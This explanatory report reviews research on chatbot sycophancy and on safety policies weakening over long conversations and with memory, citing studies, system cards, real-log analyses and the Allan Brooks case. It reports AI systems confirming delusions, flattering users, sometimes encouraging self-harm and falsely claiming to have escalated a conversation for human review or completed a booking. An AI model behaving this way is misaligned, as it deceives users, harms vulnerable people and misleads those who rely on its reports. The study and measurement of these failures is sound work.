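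The effect of the accuracy prompt is more useful for judging standing rules. This explicit instruction cut sycophancy sharply in every model, so models can resist this kind of pressure far better than they do by default. The models didn't become stubborn either, as the judge found no refusals to accept valid new evidence in any of the 16 runs.

But models given the accuracy prompt often became cold. A company that tested only for sycophancy would pick that prompt and might then face complaints like those that followed GPT-5. Retention or thumbs-down votes could reveal the coldness, though the researchers didn't measure whether real users mind it enough to leave. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, avoided most of this problem. With it, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 8.2%, and the model never failed to acknowledge the user. The researchers tuned that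 prompt against their own grading criteria, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Failures tended to come late in the conversation. The judge quoted the sentence that best showed each failure. With the ordinary prompt, 6% of those sentences came from the first reply, 17% from the second, 20% from the third, 26% from the fourth and 31% from the fifth. However, the clearest failure isn't always the first. The simulated user also pushed harder as the conversation went on, so the increase could come from stronger pressure, the conversation's length or both.

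A single transcript is weak evidence in tests like these. Repeating a sycophancy scenario with the same model changed the verdict in 29% of pairs. The overall rates moved by only 3 to 5 points because the changes went in both directions.

### What the conversation contains

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the length of a conversation from its content. They gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages written from the point of view of invented people and meant to invite agreement. Each model wrote one reply to each message. The researchers varied what came before the message and compared the results with those for the message alone.

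| What the model read first | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens that included an invented person's conversations, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's profile, then the technical questions | +2.42 |
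| The user's profile, then the same person's conversations | +3.53 |

A one-paragraph profile of the user raised agreement more than roughly 25,000 words of conversation did. The profile raised agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different person, while technical text slightly lowered it.

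The content of a long conversation may therefore matter more than its length. An AI tutor might be no more likely to give in after thirty turns of algebra than at the start, but more likely to after ten turns in which the pupil talks about her fear of failing. An operator who compares adherence at turn 5 and turn 30 should also look at what users had revealed by each point.

The researchers supplied the earlier text, so a model couldn't build on its own previous concessions as it could in a real long conversation. The profiles were also invented and complete, whereas a real product's memory may have gaps.

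In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 students at US colleges who used a chatbot for two weeks. The conversations averaged 90 messages and about 34,000 tokens per person. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without any context, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

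A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by an estimated 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, so for these models the summary again had more effect than the full text. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which could account for some of the difference. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations raised the rate by 25 points and the profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

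Jain and colleagues also tried unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, with nothing in them about the student. Sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which complicates the argument about content. Gemini's figure is more reliable than Llama's, which is shaky because Llama produced gibberish after 55% of these conversations and the researchers had to exclude them.

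The two studies may disagree because their "neutral" texts were different. Technical questions have right and wrong answers, which could make a model more critical. The machine-written conversations in the student study covered general information and writing tasks, where the assistant mostly follows instructions. Neither study tested this explanation. Together, the studies show that content can matter more than length, but they don't rule out an effect of length.

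Memory also allows sycophancy to build up without a long conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular systems that save snippets of past conversations and insert them into later ones, and reports that they may increase sycophancy. A chatbot with memory could become more agreeable over twenty short sessions, and a test that counts turns within one conversation would miss it.

This suggests another way that high engagement could accompany poor adherence. Someone who returns every day gives the memory system more material than someone who visits once. If a fuller profile makes a chatbot more agreeable, its most frequent users will see the most sycophancy, even if the company never optimises for return visits. None of these studies measured retention, so the link is a hypothesis, but a company with a memory feature could test it by switching the feature off for a random group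 of regular users.

### Developers' own multi-turn tests

Developers run multi-turn tests before a release, mostly to see whether a model keeps following its safety policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, the safety instructions that the product adds improved its handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations.

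Earlier releases in 2026 followed a similar pattern. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that some replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and it largely dealt with this by changing the claude.ai system prompt. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to match new kinds of misuse and judged the model's overall safety performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6's.

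A system prompt is quick to change, but the change protects only the product that uses it. A school that builds a tutor on the same model writes its own prompt and may not include the same safety instructions. Models can follow a system prompt less well as a conversation grows, so it would be worth testing them at turn 30 as well as in the first few turns.

Pressure can come from the operator too. Anthropic reports that, compared with previous models, Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something false, when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless, and was less likely to ignore explicit constraints. A test of obedience to the operator would count both as adherence, although the first conflicts with honesty. As with the user's requests, a score means little until the tester has decided whose rule takes priority.

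The card's executive summary describes these multi-turn results in words, without per-turn failure rates or usage data. The card has sections on multi-turn harmful requests, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. No heading mentions sycophancy, emotional reliance or engagement, though the section on character traits could cover sycophancy. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, has similar multi-turn sections.

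Failure rates by turn would be most useful alongside the share of conversations that reach each turn. If a model breaks a policy in 5% of replies at turn 20, the number of people affected depends on whether one in ten conversations or one in a thousand lasts that long. A company that runs its own chatbot already has these shares in its engagement data.

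## Logs and transcripts of real conversations

Unlike tests with simulated users, records of real conversations can show how people respond when a chatbot behaves badly. But people choose their own conversations, so it is hard to tell what caused what, and a log rarely shows what happened after the user closed the app.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by agreeing that the government is plotting against her. It could distort her value judgements by telling her whether she is a good person, if she takes the answer as settled, and her actions by writing a break-up message that she sends word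 for word.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations in which these questions hardly arise, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first step also removed just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, so the published rates may be a little low.

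The table combines these results with user ratings from a separate set of conversations.

| What the chatbot could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
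| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

Each severe rate is below one in a thousand, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

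These ratings don't measure adherence directly, because the researchers didn't compare the replies with a written rule. Confirming a delusion would break almost any policy against sycophancy, but drafting a message the user asked for might not break any rule.

The study provides some evidence about how behaviour changes during a conversation. Where Claude could distort beliefs, the problem usually grew as users built on each confirmation, but it was mostly stable for value judgements and actions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss problems that build up over many.

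### What users rated highly

Claude's users can give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than this. The difference can't be more than about 20 points, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

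The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain it, but timing could explain part of it. The thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months with higher ratings. If all of them had come from June to October 2025, when the average was 82.9%, their thumbs-up rate would have been about three points above the overall baseline even if users liked them no more than other conversations from those months. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this effect.

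When conversations contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, ratings fell well below the baseline if users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but stayed above it if users appeared to have come to believe something false.

The low ratings for actions are partly a result of how actions were defined. The classifier flagged users who regretted doing something because of Claude, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Someone who still believes a false claim has no such reason to complain. Thumbs-down votes are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, which were the most common severe problem in the main sample.

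Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user might give a thumbs-up for one useful answer among forty bad ones. Users choose whether to rate, and they may do so mostly when a conversation is unusually good or bad. The study also can't show that the distortion caused the higher ratings, because no one knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. An experiment could test this by randomly giving some users the more careful reply.

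The researchers also compared each subject's share of rated conversations with how often those conversations were flagged. Across about 14 months, the correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. Any two series that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern doesn't establish what users prefer.

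A separate test examined whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would encourage distortion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and the reward model chose among them. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that encouraged distortion. The reward model was therefore less biased than raw thumbs-up votes might suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

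### Do heavy users fare worse because of the chatbot?

Anthropic's study examined conversations one at a time, so it couldn't follow people over weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mentioned earlier, followed 981 participants, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

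Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the heaviest users, who had the worst outcomes on average, also had more emotional conversations, which sometimes included pet names or discussions of AI consciousness.

The researchers in this experiment randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, so it supports conclusions about the effects of those differences. Participants largely decided for themselves how long to talk to the chatbot, so a comparison between heavy and light users is no better protected against other explanations than one from an ordinary survey.

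Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on any of its 1,000 study participants, but the 200 who are lonely use it for 20 minutes a day and the other 800 use it for 5. The fifth of participants who use it most would still all be lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would help, but it would miss someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then became lonelier and started using the chatbot more.

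Heavy use could also harm people's wellbeing, or heavy use and poor wellbeing could reinforce each other. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, for example by giving a daily limit to randomly chosen participants. The results also cover only people's wellbeing, so they can't show whether the chatbot broke its rules more often with heavy users.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

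For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. All 19 people's logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and its labels matched those of the majority of human reviewers on 77.9% of a test sample.

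These logs can be used to check directly whether the chatbot followed a familiar safety policy of discouraging self-harm and referring people to help. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The rates could be much lower among ordinary users, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed.

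In the same study, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot had implied that it was sentient.

The result mostly shows that long conversations contain a larger share of romantic messages, because the calculation compares messages at the same relative position. Halfway through a conversation, for example, the number of messages remaining is half the total. The calculation can't establish that romance keeps people talking, since romance may instead develop only after people have talked for a long time. Moore and colleagues allow for both explanations.

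Conversation length would also have understated these people's use. The median conversation had only 14 messages, even though some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. A company would have to add up each person's messages across conversations to see how heavy their use was.

### A million words with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, talked to ChatGPT in May 2025 until he believed he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcript, which ran to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT also told Brooks he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die.

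Brooks eventually broke free with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, it said it was escalating the conversation for internal review. He asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT replied that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

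OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether OpenAI's systems had flagged anything. Brooks could not check ChatGPT's claims to the contrary from inside the chat. The booking assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues told a similar lie when it said that a failed booking had succeeded.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he objected, a second reply described how chatbots make things up and encouraged him to press thumbs-down on bad answers. In the ratings of Claude, people who had adopted a false belief tended to rate the conversation well, which suggests that this advice came too late. While Brooks believed in his discovery, he had little reason to press thumbs-down on the replies that confirmed it.

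Adler ran safety classifiers over parts of the transcript to find out whether software could have caught the problem. OpenAI and MIT had developed the classifiers and released them publicly earlier that year, according to Futurism. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming Brooks's uniqueness.

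Without the same scores for ordinary conversations, it is hard to know how well the classifiers would have singled out this conversation. If they also flagged half of all harmless chats, OpenAI would have had far too many alarms to investigate. But the high rates in this conversation would at least have been a good reason for someone to read the transcript.

Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the excessive validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on conversations at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs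 of distress.

### How Brooks would have looked on a dashboard

Nolan (2025), in Fortune's Chinese edition, reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours and the delusional episode about three weeks. That would average about 14 hours a day, or about 11 if the episode lasted four weeks. An engagement dashboard would probably have recorded these hours.

| Metric | Probable entry for Brooks |
|---|---|
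| Time in the product | 11 to 14 hours a day |
| Active days | Nearly every day |
| Day-7 return | Returned |
| Thumbs-down votes | Few or none until he stopped believing |

By these measures, Brooks would have been one of ChatGPT's most successful users. At 12 hours a day, he would have added as much to total time as 72 people who each spent ten minutes. If OpenAI ranked versions by average time, a version that produced a few more users like him could rank higher. Daily return, which OpenAI was tracking when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update, is less sensitive to extreme use, because he would have counted once a day no matter how long he spent.

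Neither metric would have distinguished him from a programmer who kept ChatGPT open all day for work. If he stopped using ChatGPT once he realised what had happened, the retention figures would have recorded his recovery as the loss of a user.

Extreme values can still serve as a warning. A company could have someone review a sample of conversations from people who suddenly start using a chatbot for ten hours a day, provided it has permission to read them. A less intrusive approach is to remind people to take breaks during long sessions, as OpenAI began doing in August 2025. OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

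### What OpenAI says about long conversations

Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged more broadly that the company's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many more messages.

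OpenAI has access to the real conversations, so its admission of instruction drift in a safety policy is stronger evidence than extrapolation from tests of style rules. But OpenAI gave no failure rate by turn, so the admission doesn't show how quickly the safeguards weakened or how many people were affected. OpenAI also didn't say whether the length of a conversation or the user's persistence mattered more.

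In September, OpenAI outlined a 120-day programme in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and previewed a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, it claimed in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an update had cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

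The Decoder reports that compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional dependency. OpenAI also said that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations.

That last figure would be a strong result if it meant that 95% of whole conversations contained no failure. If it instead meant 95% of individual replies, and failures were independent, only about 60% of conversations with ten risky turns would have no failures.

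OpenAI had added safety summaries, which give the model relevant context about risks that emerge over time, by the time GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and without them. If that holds outside OpenAI's internal tests, the company improved adherence with little or no loss of user satisfaction. OpenAI has also described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

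### What outside tests found

In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with its older model, GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it couldn't recognize harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI responded that it had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards for long conversations.

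*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, a later model, in simulated conversations with increasingly distressed users. When the users were also delusional, fewer than 5% of GPT-5.5's replies showed any sign of confirming the delusion, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.5 also intervened more often with delusional users than with others.

Real transcripts provide a harder test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each from the logs of 18 people who had reported harm, most of whom were probably also in the earlier study. The history was fixed: newer models received the original conversation up to a user's message and were scored on their next reply.

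| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or close personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Comparing against the first column overstates the improvement. The researchers selected excerpts because the original replies were bad, so even GPT-4o, which wrote most of those replies, did better on a second attempt. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and delusional content still falls by more than two thirds between them.

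Other companies' models varied widely. One version of Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment in 27%, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Making GPT-5.4 reason for longer had no clear effect on either behaviour, so this test is little evidence that more reasoning alone makes sensitive conversations safer.

To study the effect of conversation length, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After the researchers tried to adjust for bad behaviour already present in the history, each additional 100 messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points.

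Selection could explain some of the rise, because only excerpts from late in long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and those conversations may have been harder from the start. A cleaner comparison would use the same excerpts with and without the extra messages.

The histories are also unusually bad. They test whether a model can recover from another chatbot's mistakes, as in the earlier example of a fixed history that breaks the rule. A newer model might have kept the conversation from getting that far. Moore and colleagues also note that their test leaves out the system prompts and memory of real products, which could make behaviour better or worse. It therefore doesn't test OpenAI's safety summaries.

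*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which tested chatbots through their public interfaces, found less sycophancy and delusion reinforcement in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o. But conversations with nearly the same average level of a behaviour could follow very different paths from turn to turn, so even a good average can hide how a conversation develops. When the researchers tested the same model endpoint (the connection that developers use) two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A company's customers therefore can't assume that an earlier test still describes the chatbot they are using. None of these outside tests covers GPT-6 Astra.
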